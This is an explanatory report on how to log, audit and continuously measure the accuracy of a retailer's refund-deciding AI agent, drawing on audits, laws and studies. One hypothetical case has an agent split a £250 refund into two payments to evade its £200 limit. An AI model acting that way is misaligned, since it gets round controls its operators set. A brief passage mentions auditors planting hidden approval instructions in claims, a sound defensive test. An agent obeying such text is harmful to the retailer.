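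The hardest choice is what to count as a complaint. Customers may have years to go to court, and setting C to that limit would mean storing millions of photographs for a few lawsuits. It makes more sense to keep content longer only for claims in dispute. The retailer also needs a way to pause deletion. If it suspects that version 15 of the instruction is faulty, it should keep the content of every claim decided under that version until the investigation ends.

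### Who needs to read the log

Few readers need the whole record.

| Reader | What they need | What they can usually do without |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's claims reviewer | Everything about the claim under review | Other customers' claims |
| Retailer's engineers | Versions, steps, results and labels for all claims | Names, messages and photographs, except in a small sample |
| Software firm that supplies the agent | Versions, failed steps and types of error | Customers' identities |
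| Auditor | The whole chain, and the content of a random sample | The content of other claims |
| Regulator | Records relevant to its inquiry, and staff who can explain them | Unrelated claims |
| Customer | Their own record | Other customers' records |

The auditor should choose the sample, because a retailer that chose it could leave out its worst decisions. The customer's access may support a request for an explanation. The European Data Protection Board considers the right of access compatible even with blockchains.

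Under the EU AI Act as amended, the AI Office can order companies it supervises to provide access to their systems and explain them, and its inspectors can copy or seal records. National bodies that protect fundamental rights ask for documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. That authority can then request them from the provider or deployer.

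Sometimes the people who make decisions should not see part of the record. For example, California requires employers to store data on new hires' sex, race and national origin separately from the files available to those responsible for personnel decisions. An auditor can then use the data to test for discrimination without exposing it to managers who might use it to discriminate.

The system should record each time someone reads the decision log. If each claim has its own encryption key, the program that hands out keys can save the reader's name, the time, the claim and the reason before it releases one. An employee who opened 3,000 claims on a Sunday would stand out in these records. The system also needs to record searches of the unencrypted fields, including the number of results. Readers must not be able to edit this access log. It contains personal data about staff, so it needs its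 own storage period.

The EU AI Act now allows companies to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases in an AI system. They must document who has access to the data, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended, whichever comes first.

An access log does not record what a reader does with the data afterwards. If an auditor exports 400 claims in readable form, those copies stay readable after the retailer deletes the keys. The auditor should work on the retailer's system or agree to delete the copies by a set date.

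Strict limits can also slow the diagnosis of faults, as Anthropic's privacy controls did with its models in 2025. The retailer could prepare for this by letting two managers jointly approve temporary access to a few hundred claims from an affected week.

### When two companies each hold half

Suppose the software firm runs the agent on its own servers. It then holds the model calls, the settings and the exact instruction, while the retailer holds the customer's details, the payment and the outcome label. Neither company can trace the errors to version 15 using only its own records.

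*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and describes how an agent's action can be spread across the person who requests it, the organisation that operates the agent, the agents that plan and carry it out, and the outside service that receives the request. It argues that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. It finds that few documented deployments reliably achieve all three from end to end.

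The AI Act's storage duties do not close this gap, because each company has to keep only the logs under its own control. If the firm deleted its logs after six months and the retailer kept its logs for a year, both could meet the minimum. If a customer then sued in month eight, the retailer could prove the denial but could not reconstruct how it was reached.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, such as the AI model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added fines for breaking this rule. The rule would help the software firm get records from the model's developer, but it gives the retailer no equivalent right to records from the firm.

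California's rule leaves a similar gap. An earlier draft required anyone who sold or provided a decision system to keep the data, but the law firm Littler reports that the final text dropped this requirement. A supplier that performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, such as screening applicants, may still count as an employer. Otherwise the employer must keep the data even if the supplier has it, so Data Protection Report suggests that contracts require suppliers to keep the data or hand it over.

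For refunds, the contract should require the retailer and the firm to put the same decision number on their records, keep them for the same period, and pause deletion when either reports a dispute. It should also specify how quickly the firm must produce its half of the records and what happens to the logs when the contract ends. Erasure has to cover both halves. The firm could encrypt its content with the retailer's key for each claim, so that deleting one key makes both halves unreadable. The firm's engineers would then need the retailer's permission to read a failed claim, which would slow repairs but leave a record of each access.

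## Measuring accuracy once or measuring it repeatedly

With a complete log that the right people can read, the retailer could measure its refund agent's accuracy every week. It could also pay an outside firm to examine the agent once a year, which would cost less and might be more thorough. The argument for measuring repeatedly has four premises:

1. Accuracy depends on the AI model, its instructions and its tools, and also on which cases arrive and which answers are right for them.
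2. Each of these can change after an audit.
3. The people who rely on the audit often receive no notice of the change.
4. An audit result describes only the system that ran at the time and the cases that the auditor sampled.

If all four hold, an old audit is weak evidence of the system's current accuracy, so someone has to either establish that nothing important has changed since the audit or measure accuracy again.

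| What can change | Refund example | Who would know first |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The supplier alters how its servers run the model | The supplier |
| Instructions | Version 15 drops the sentence about the courier's notes | The retailer's operations team |
| Tools | The courier's system starts to return only the latest delivery note | The courier |
| Cases (input drift) | After Christmas, more customers return electronics | Nobody, until someone counts the claims |
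| Right answers (concept drift) | A new law gives customers longer to return goods | The retailer's lawyers |

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. If the retailer always learned of changes at once, it could order a new audit only after each change. It could also prevent some changes by locking the instruction and paying for a fixed release of the model. But it can't stop customers from sending different claims, and it often can't see what a supplier or courier has changed.

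### What a yearly audit would miss

Suppose the outside firm reviews 1,000 randomly chosen claims from week 4 and finds that the agent decided 950 of them correctly, or 95%. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is:

```
1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.0135, or about 1.4 percentage points
```

The agent's accuracy in week 4 was therefore probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. The margin covers only the luck of the sample. It makes no allowance for the faulty instruction that goes live in week 9. If the firm returns a year after its first visit, in week 56, the fault will have run for 47 weeks:

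```
extra errors a week  = 20,000 × (9% − 5%) = 800
weeks 9 to 55        = 47
total                = 47 × 800 = 37,600
```

This is close to the worst case, because the fault begins soon after the audit and nobody notices it before the next one. A fault that began at a random point in the year would run for 26 weeks on average and cause 20,800 extra errors. If the retailer reviewed a sample every four weeks, it could detect the fall in accuracy in week 12, after about 2,400 extra errors. It would need more time to label the decisions and correct the instruction.

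The second audit would probably detect the fall, since a result near 91% would be well outside the first audit's margin. It would not show when the fall happened, because two figures a year apart are equally consistent with a sudden drop in week 9, a sudden drop in week 50 and a slow decline. Reviewing older claims would not help the auditor date the fall, because the retailer deletes the content of undisputed claims after 21 weeks. By week 56 it would have nothing from before week 35, so every claim left to review would come from after the fall.

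### Three infrastructure bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of drops in quality that its own tests missed. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | Traffic affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
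| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published |
| The likeliest next word sometimes disappeared | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests; no share published |

The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse. Some users were affected more than others, because a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

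The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third came from a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for particular chips. Engineers had unknowingly hidden this fault with a workaround in December 2024 and exposed it when they removed the workaround.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent that Anthropic opened an investigation, which uncovered all three bugs. Anthropic was already running benchmarks and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were noisy. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.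 When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's server change.

Customers learned the cause 35 days after the first bug appeared. The earliest explanation on Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September.

A retailer using Sonnet 4 at the time would have seen the same model name, instruction and settings in every decision record, so the version fields that expose the week 9 fault would not have exposed this one. An audit of 1,000 claims might also have missed it. If every claim needed five model calls, as the kettle claim did, a bug in 0.8% of requests could affect up to 4% of claims. If the agent then got a fifth of those claims wrong that it would otherwise have got right, accuracy would fall by up to 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the audit's margin of error.

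Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one, and it committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release and planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

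The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concerns changes to Claude Code and two related products. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic that each change affected.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | How Anthropic found the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Feedback from users |
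| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | Investigation of users' reports |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | Wider tests, with lines of the instruction removed one at a time |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, lowering the default effort from high to medium because users had complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. It explained why in a message within the program. Its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks at medium effort. In this case the tests detected the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

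The second change was meant to save money and time for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted Claude's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later step too, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

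The third change closely resembles the retailer's. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in every session. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

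One user found evidence of a change without access to Anthropic's systems. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of the analysis, and a shift in working habits doesn't establish how many of the edits were wrong. But the case suggests that a customer who keeps detailed records can notice a change in a supplier's product without relying on the supplier's account.

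In both episodes, Anthropic relied on complaints to find out about the problem. Fewer people watch an autonomous agent, so there are fewer who might complain. InfoQ quotes a user who made this point about automated pipelines, where a drop in quality may not be noticed until several tasks later. The problem is worse for refunds, because most of the agent's errors are wrong approvals, which customers don't report.

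Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the Claude Code system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality will go out gradually, after a longer trial. More of its staff will also use the public version.

These two accounts come from one company, so they do not establish how often such faults occur elsewhere. They are good evidence for the second and third premises, since a supplier with a strong incentive to protect its product made it worse with six separate changes. Anthropic told users about the lower default effort, but it did not at first recognise the harm from the other five changes, so it could not warn anyone. The accounts also weaken any simple case for repeated measurement. Anthropic was already testing regularly, but its tests missed most of the harm because they did not resemble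 customers' use closely enough.

### Earlier studies of accuracy after release

The best-known study of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

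Part of this was a change in format. The June version of GPT-4 was worse at following the instruction to return only code. It put extra marks around the code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The prime-number result has a similar weakness. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical commentary, repeated the test with 500 non-prime numbers. It found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so the apparent drop in accuracy was mostly a change in the model's default guess. The 84.0% and 51.1% figures come from the later version of the study, which used equal numbers of primes and non-primes.

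The commentary distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). It accepts that a change in behaviour can break a product even when capability is intact. The retailer faces this risk. If a new release of the model wrote "claim not approved" where the claims system expects "deny", the agent could judge claims as well as before and still leave customers without an answer.

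In an earlier study, *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of time on models that nobody had altered. They trained four standard kinds of prediction model on a year of data and tested them on data from later dates, using 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models stayed accurate for years, and others failed abruptly after a long period of good results, in one case about a year. These were small models that predicted numbers, so the 91% figure can't be applied to a language model that reads refund claims. Even so, a model that fails abruptly could pass an annual audit shortly beforehand.

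Medical AI provides more recent evidence, although much of it also comes from older models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews research on how such systems degrade. In one study, models that predicted hospital deaths from 1.83 million Maryland patient records remained effective for more than a year after training but gradually declined. In another, models of acute kidney injury still distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones over nine years, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the actual rates.

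The kidney result matters for any agent that reports its confidence. Suppose the retailer sends an employee every claim that the agent decides with confidence below 0.8. If decisions made with 0.9 confidence were once right 90% of the time and are now right 75% of the time, the agent may still rank easy claims above hard ones, but the 0.8 threshold no longer sends the employee all the claims that need checking.

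Guan and colleagues also describe a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 the same radiology examination twice, several months apart, and it chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. A different answer may be a better one, so this does not measure a loss of accuracy. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured both accuracy and changed answers on a US medical licensing examination. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the later version had corrected some old mistakes while making a larger number of new ones. A refund agent could likewise stay 95% accurate after an update while wrongly refusing a different group of customers, and repeated accuracy measurements would not show the change.

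### What an audit can do better

An audit allows more depth than repeated measurement. If the retailer spread a review of 1,000 claims over a year, it could check about 19 a week, and each weekly estimate would have a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points. An auditor can also spend a day on a single difficult claim, phone the courier, and interview the employee who wrote the instruction.

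Independence is a second advantage. A retailer that tracks its system's accuracy itself chooses which claims to review, who labels them and what counts as correct. The operations manager who approved version 15 might also supervise the reviewers.

An auditor can also attack the system by submitting invented claims with edited photographs, or with hidden text telling the agent to approve the refund. This can reveal a weakness before it costs anything. A series of weekly samples covers the claims that customers happen to send, so it would detect the weakness only after fraudsters had begun to use it.

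A series can also repeat the same flawed measurement. Suppose the retailer counts a decision as wrong only if the customer complains and an employee agrees. Even if all 200 customers who are wrongly refused complain, the retailer will never count the 800 wrong approvals. It would report 99% accuracy every week when the true figure was 95%. The repeated result would make the number look more reliable, though one careful audit would expose the mistake.

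These are good reasons to have audits, but they concern the quality of a single measurement, not how long it stays valid. Even after a perfect audit in week 4, the week 9 fault would go undetected until somebody measured again. The retailer could measure accuracy itself every week and have an auditor test that measurement once a year. The auditor would draw a fresh sample, label it without seeing the retailer's labels, and compare the two sets of labels.

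How often to measure accuracy also depends on how many decisions the agent makes. If a small shop's agent decided 20 claims a week and had the same fall in accuracy, it would make about 38 extra errors in 47 weeks. A yearly review and prompt attention to complaints might be enough for that shop.

### What annual audit laws can and cannot show

Legislators have so far mostly required audits at fixed intervals. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless the tool has had a bias audit within the previous year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that an independent auditor must at least calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how often it scores them highly. The auditor then divides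 each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

This can reveal unequal treatment, but it does not measure accuracy. A tool that selected applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be useless for finding good candidates. The law does not require an employer to act on the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It also does not specify what period the data must cover, so an audit less than a year old may describe much older decisions.

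*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that a series of yearly audits could seldom show whether a tool was becoming fairer or less fair. The researchers collected 44 reports covering 116 audits from the law's first 16 months. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to use data from the same period as before. Employers or auditors often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a changed ratio reflected a changed tool. They recommend that future laws require version numbers, data periods and a permanent public archive.

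*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also don't specify how the auditor should gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Some auditors whose reports Gerchick and colleagues read had tested tools with invented data, and at least one had generated the applicants' scores at random.

Weak enforcement makes the reports even less reliable. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had found one problem in 32 published audits, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

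Illinois will instead require audits of AI developers' compliance with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. The Act applies to developers of the most powerful AI models, and from 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks, which are a developer's published procedures for managing catastrophic risks. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

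Illinois auditors will have better access than readers of New York's reports. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must give auditors everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents they have published. The public will see only a summary and a redacted report.

| Question | New York City audit | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select some groups less often? | Yes, if the data are adequate | No |
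| Does the developer follow its safety procedures? | No | Yes |
| How often are the decisions right? | No | No |
| When did performance change? | At best, between one year's report and the next | Not directly |

Neither law would have required anyone to measure the faults that Anthropic described, because worse programming help is not hiring bias and is usually not a catastrophic risk. Besides the yearly audit, Illinois requires large developers to send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state, normally every three months, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Cooley.

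Illinois's focus on internal controls would suit a refund agent better than New York's yearly statistics. An auditor who examined the retailer's controls in week 4 could have asked whether anyone tests new instructions before release and how soon the retailer would notice a drop in accuracy. The answers would still have been useful in week 9, when the 95% figure was already out of date.

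## Finding out which decisions were right

Somebody has to label the agent's decisions as right or wrong, whether the retailer measures accuracy once or every week. Two careful people may label the same decision differently because they apply different standards.

### Three standards for one refund

A customer reports that a £45 lamp arrived broken and sends a photograph. The refund policy requires the retailer to pay if a photograph shows the damage and the claim arrives within 30 days, so the agent pays. Three weeks later the customer's return parcel reaches the warehouse with an undamaged lamp inside.

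| Standard | Was the payment right? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A later event | No | The lamp was not broken |
| The written policy, applied to what the agent saw | Yes | The photograph and the date met the conditions |
| What a competent person would have decided | No | An experienced employee would have noticed that the photograph showed a different lamp |

A later event is hard to dispute, but it may depend on facts that nobody could have known when the decision was made. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, argues that outcomes measure decision quality directly only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker had enough information to learn the real probabilities. The lamp payment cost the retailer £45, but paying based on a photograph may still be cheaper than inspecting every lamp.

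An event can also be a poor substitute for what the retailer wants to know. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* gives a medical example, in which healthcare costs are used to estimate how much care people need. Events also take time. Card companies, for example, learn whether a payment was fraudulent only after days or weeks, as Solozobov notes in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

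Reviewers can apply the written policy more consistently, as long as they use the policy itself and not the agent's instruction. If they checked the week 9 decisions against version 15 of the instruction, which was faulty, they might mark the kettle denial as right.

Asking what a competent person would have decided helps with cases that the policy's writers did not foresee, but it takes skilled labour, and skilled people disagree. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* concludes that it could not credibly list the correct choices for its own experiment on insurance.

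The retailer can store a label for each standard, but its accuracy series has to use one standard throughout. The invented 5% error rate is based on what the policy requires given the true facts of each claim, so the lamp payment counts as an error.

### Right results reached in forbidden ways

An agent can also pay a customer the right amount in a way it isn't allowed to. Suppose the retailer owes a customer £250 and the agent, which may pay up to £200, sends £150 and then £100. The result is right, but the agent has evaded its limit. Next time it might do the same with a claim that a supervisor would have refused.

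*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and must get explicit confirmation before placing one. In one test conversation, the customer mentions a new dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A reviewer who checked only the final order would find that it matched the cart. To judge how the agent acted, the reviewer has to compare the allergy with what was already in the cart. Many tests of agents check only the final result, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this cannot show at which step the agent went wrong.

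Each decision therefore needs two labels, one for the result and one for the conduct. Software can assign much of the conduct label from the step records, for example by adding up the payments on an order and comparing the total with the agent's limit. The retailer should calculate accuracy from the result label alone. If it combined the two, an agent that made fewer mistakes but broke more rules could appear unchanged.

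### Selective labels

Wrong denials are more likely to be discovered than wrong approvals, because customers may appeal a refusal but seldom report a refund they didn't deserve. Suppose customers appeal half of the week's 200 wrong denials and nobody discovers any of the wrong approvals. The log then contains 100 known errors in 20,000 decisions, so the agent's apparent accuracy is 99.5%, although its true accuracy is 95%. If the retailer made appeals so tedious that only 50 customers completed one, the apparent accuracy would rise to 99.75%.

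*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this problem its name and studied it in bail decisions. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, and the judge may have chosen them using information that is not in the file.

The researchers' solution, called contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known. It then removes those whom a predictive model rates as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to return with how many of those the stricter judge released do. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also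 uses the fact that a person who gets no label under one decision-maker might have got one under another. These methods offer little help with the refund agent, because all its copies follow the same instruction.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. If an officer approved a loan that an AI model would have refused, the company could check whether the borrower repaid. It had no repayment record for loans that officers refused and the model would have approved. Suppose officers refused 4,000 of 20,000 applications, and the model would have approved 500 of the 4,000. Depending on how many of those 500 applicants would have repaid, these cases alone could make the model anything from 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the officers to 2.5 points more accurate.

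Statistical adjustment often cannot close such a gap, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). An analyst can give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble the unlabelled ones, but this fails if some kinds of case never receive a label. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches exact answers only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of a label and that labels are assigned at random among cases with the same recorded features. The retailer can make both assumptions true by choosing claims for review at random.

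### Weighted random samples

The simplest design gives every decision the same chance of review. If employees review 400 random claims a week and find 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points.

The retailer may want to review some claims, such as appeals, more often than others. It must then weight each reviewed claim by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 150 customers appeal and the agent was wrong in 100 of those cases. Employees review every appeal and a random 2% (397) of the other 19,850 claims. Those other claims contain 900 errors, so the employees should find about 18 of them in the 2% sample.

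```
unweighted error rate  = (100 + 18) / (150 + 397)      = 21.6%

estimated errors       = 100 × (1 / 1.00) + 18 × (1 / 0.02)
                       = 100 + 900                     = 1,000
weighted error rate    = 1,000 / 20,000                = 5%
```

Each of the 18 errors represents 50 claims, so the estimated error rate depends partly on which claims happened to be sampled. The margin of error is about 2 percentage points, giving a range of roughly 3% to 7%.

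Weighting can't account for claims that had no chance of being selected. If the retailer excluded refunds below £20 from review, it would learn nothing about them, however many other claims it checked. The software should draw the sample and store each claim's chance of selection in its decision record so that an auditor can repeat the calculation. Employees also have to finish reviewing every claim drawn, because the sample is no longer random if they skip the difficult ones.

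A random review can still miss errors that do not show in the file. A reviewer reading the lamp claim may believe the photograph, as the agent did. To find these errors, the retailer could ask a random sample of approved customers to return the item and have the warehouse open every parcel. A lender would have to grant a random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse, which costs more and may harm borrowers who cannot repay.

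### Human review

A reviewer who knows that the agent denied a claim may look for reasons to agree. The retailer should therefore show reviewers the claim as it stood just before the decision, without the agent's verdict, confidence or stated reason. It also has to remove anything that reveals the outcome, such as a later notice to the customer or a payment. The reviewer then decides the claim independently, and software compares the two decisions.

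Some claims should go to two reviewers who work separately. Suppose two employees each judge the same 400 claims and each conclude that the agent was wrong on 20.

| | Second reviewer: agent right | Second reviewer: agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: agent right | 370 | 10 |
| First reviewer: agent wrong | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 380 of the 400 claims, or 95%. But two people who each picked 20 claims at random would agree on about 90.5%, because most claims would end up in neither pile. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

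```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905)
      = 0.47
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The figure is low here because the reviewers agree on only 10 of the 30 claims that either marked as wrong. A third person can settle the 20 disputes, but the retailer should keep both reviewers' original labels. If disagreement rises later, the policy may have become unclear or the claims harder.

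*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out that even random labelling mistakes raise a system's measured error rate when the system has not become any worse. If reviewers mislabelled 3% of claims at random, a true error rate of 5% would appear as 7.7%. One precaution is to have somebody challenge each reported error. In the largest batch that Zhang and colleagues examined, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and a second reviewer then tried to refute each one, confirming 85 and explicitly rejecting 22.

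The wording of the question matters too. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked one group of people whether an image or text had certain features, such as whether a school meal was high in sugar. The researchers then used those answers to decide whether the item broke a rule against such features. They showed another group the rule and asked directly whether the item broke it. Twenty people judged each of 2,000 items in each of four settings, under both conditions.

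People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they judged only the features. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and for a building's rules on dogs, and under 8 points for a dress code and for online comments. Telling the people who judged features what the features were for did not remove the difference. The rules were invented and the participants were paid online workers, so the difference may be smaller among trained claims staff. Still, if the retailer wants to know whether it should have paid a claim, it should ask its reviewers that question. Asking whether a photograph shows misuse and working out the verdict afterwards may give different answers.

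### Override rates

Many companies already count how often staff reverse an AI system's decisions. This override rate can differ from the system's error rate, so reporting it as the error rate can be misleading. Suppose supervisors review 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. They reverse 15 of the wrong decisions and 5 of the right ones. The override rate is 2%, while the error rate is 5%.

In week 9, the same number of decisions would contain 90 errors. If busier supervisors noticed only 14 of them and reversed 6 correct decisions, the override rate would still be 2%. The rate could also rise without any new errors, for example if a manager told staff to pay loyal customers whatever the policy said.

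An override depends on both the agent and the person watching it. D'Amour notes that nobody can observe how that person would have decided the same case without the AI's answer. A randomised trial can measure the average effect of seeing the answer. The retailer could send some claims to employees who see the agent's answer and others to employees who don't, then check a sample from each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose work D'Amour discusses, showed that such a trial can identify the difference in accuracy between the two groups even when some outcomes are hidden.

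### Correcting a grader's count

An AI grader can review all 20,000 claims a week, which is more than employees can manage. At workshops that Rao and colleagues organised, participants asked how human labelling should work alongside AI graders. The statistical answer is to use human labels to measure the grader's mistakes.

The simplest graders judge only from the material they are given. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys a newer kind that runs explicit checks before it decides. When grading a refund decision, for example, it might look up the courier's note. Both kinds sometimes miss errors and sometimes flag decisions that were right.

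Suppose the retailer's grader catches 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 4% of correct ones.

| | True error rate 5% | True error rate 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that the grader flags | 800 of 1,000 | 1,440 of 1,800 |
| Correct decisions that the grader flags | 760 of 19,000 | 728 of 18,200 |
| Total flagged | 1,560 | 2,168 |
| Error rate the grader reports | 7.8% | 10.8% |

The grader overcounts errors in both weeks because there are so many correct decisions that even a low false-alarm rate produces hundreds of false flags. It also understates the rise in the error rate, measuring 3 percentage points when the true rise is 4. If the true error rate were above 16.7%, the grader would undercount errors.

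The correction follows from writing the flagged share as a sum of its two parts. Let e be the true error rate, f the share of decisions flagged, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate:

```
f = c × e + a × (1 − e)
f = a + (c − a) × e
e = (f − a) / (c − a)

first eight weeks:  (0.078 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04)  = 0.05
week 9:             (0.1084 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.09
```

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this form for a failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to accuracy and derives a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both the graded decisions and the human labels used to estimate c and a.

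The retailer can estimate the two rates from the 400 claims that employees review. These contain about 20 wrong decisions and 380 correct ones, and the grader judges the other 19,600 claims alone. Leaving out the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, the margin is:

```
1.96 × √[ f(1−f)/19,600 + e²c(1−c)/20 + (1−e)²a(1−a)/380 ] / (c − a)
  = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points
```

This is wider than the 2.1 points from the 400 human reviews alone. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between pairs of AI answers. None of the seven graders they placed on their map was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena for corrected grading to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

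A correction also assumes that c and a still hold for the decisions being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. Among pairs labelled by humans, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs, including pairs of human reviews, a type absent from the labelled set. They describe the assumption as plausible but untested.

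For the refund agent, the assumption could fail when the retailer most needs it to hold. The agent's new errors in week 9 come from ignoring the courier's notes. If the grader tends to ignore them too, its overall catch rate might fall to 50%. It would then flag 8.1% of decisions, and the old correction would give an error rate of 5.4%, hiding most of the rise to 9%.

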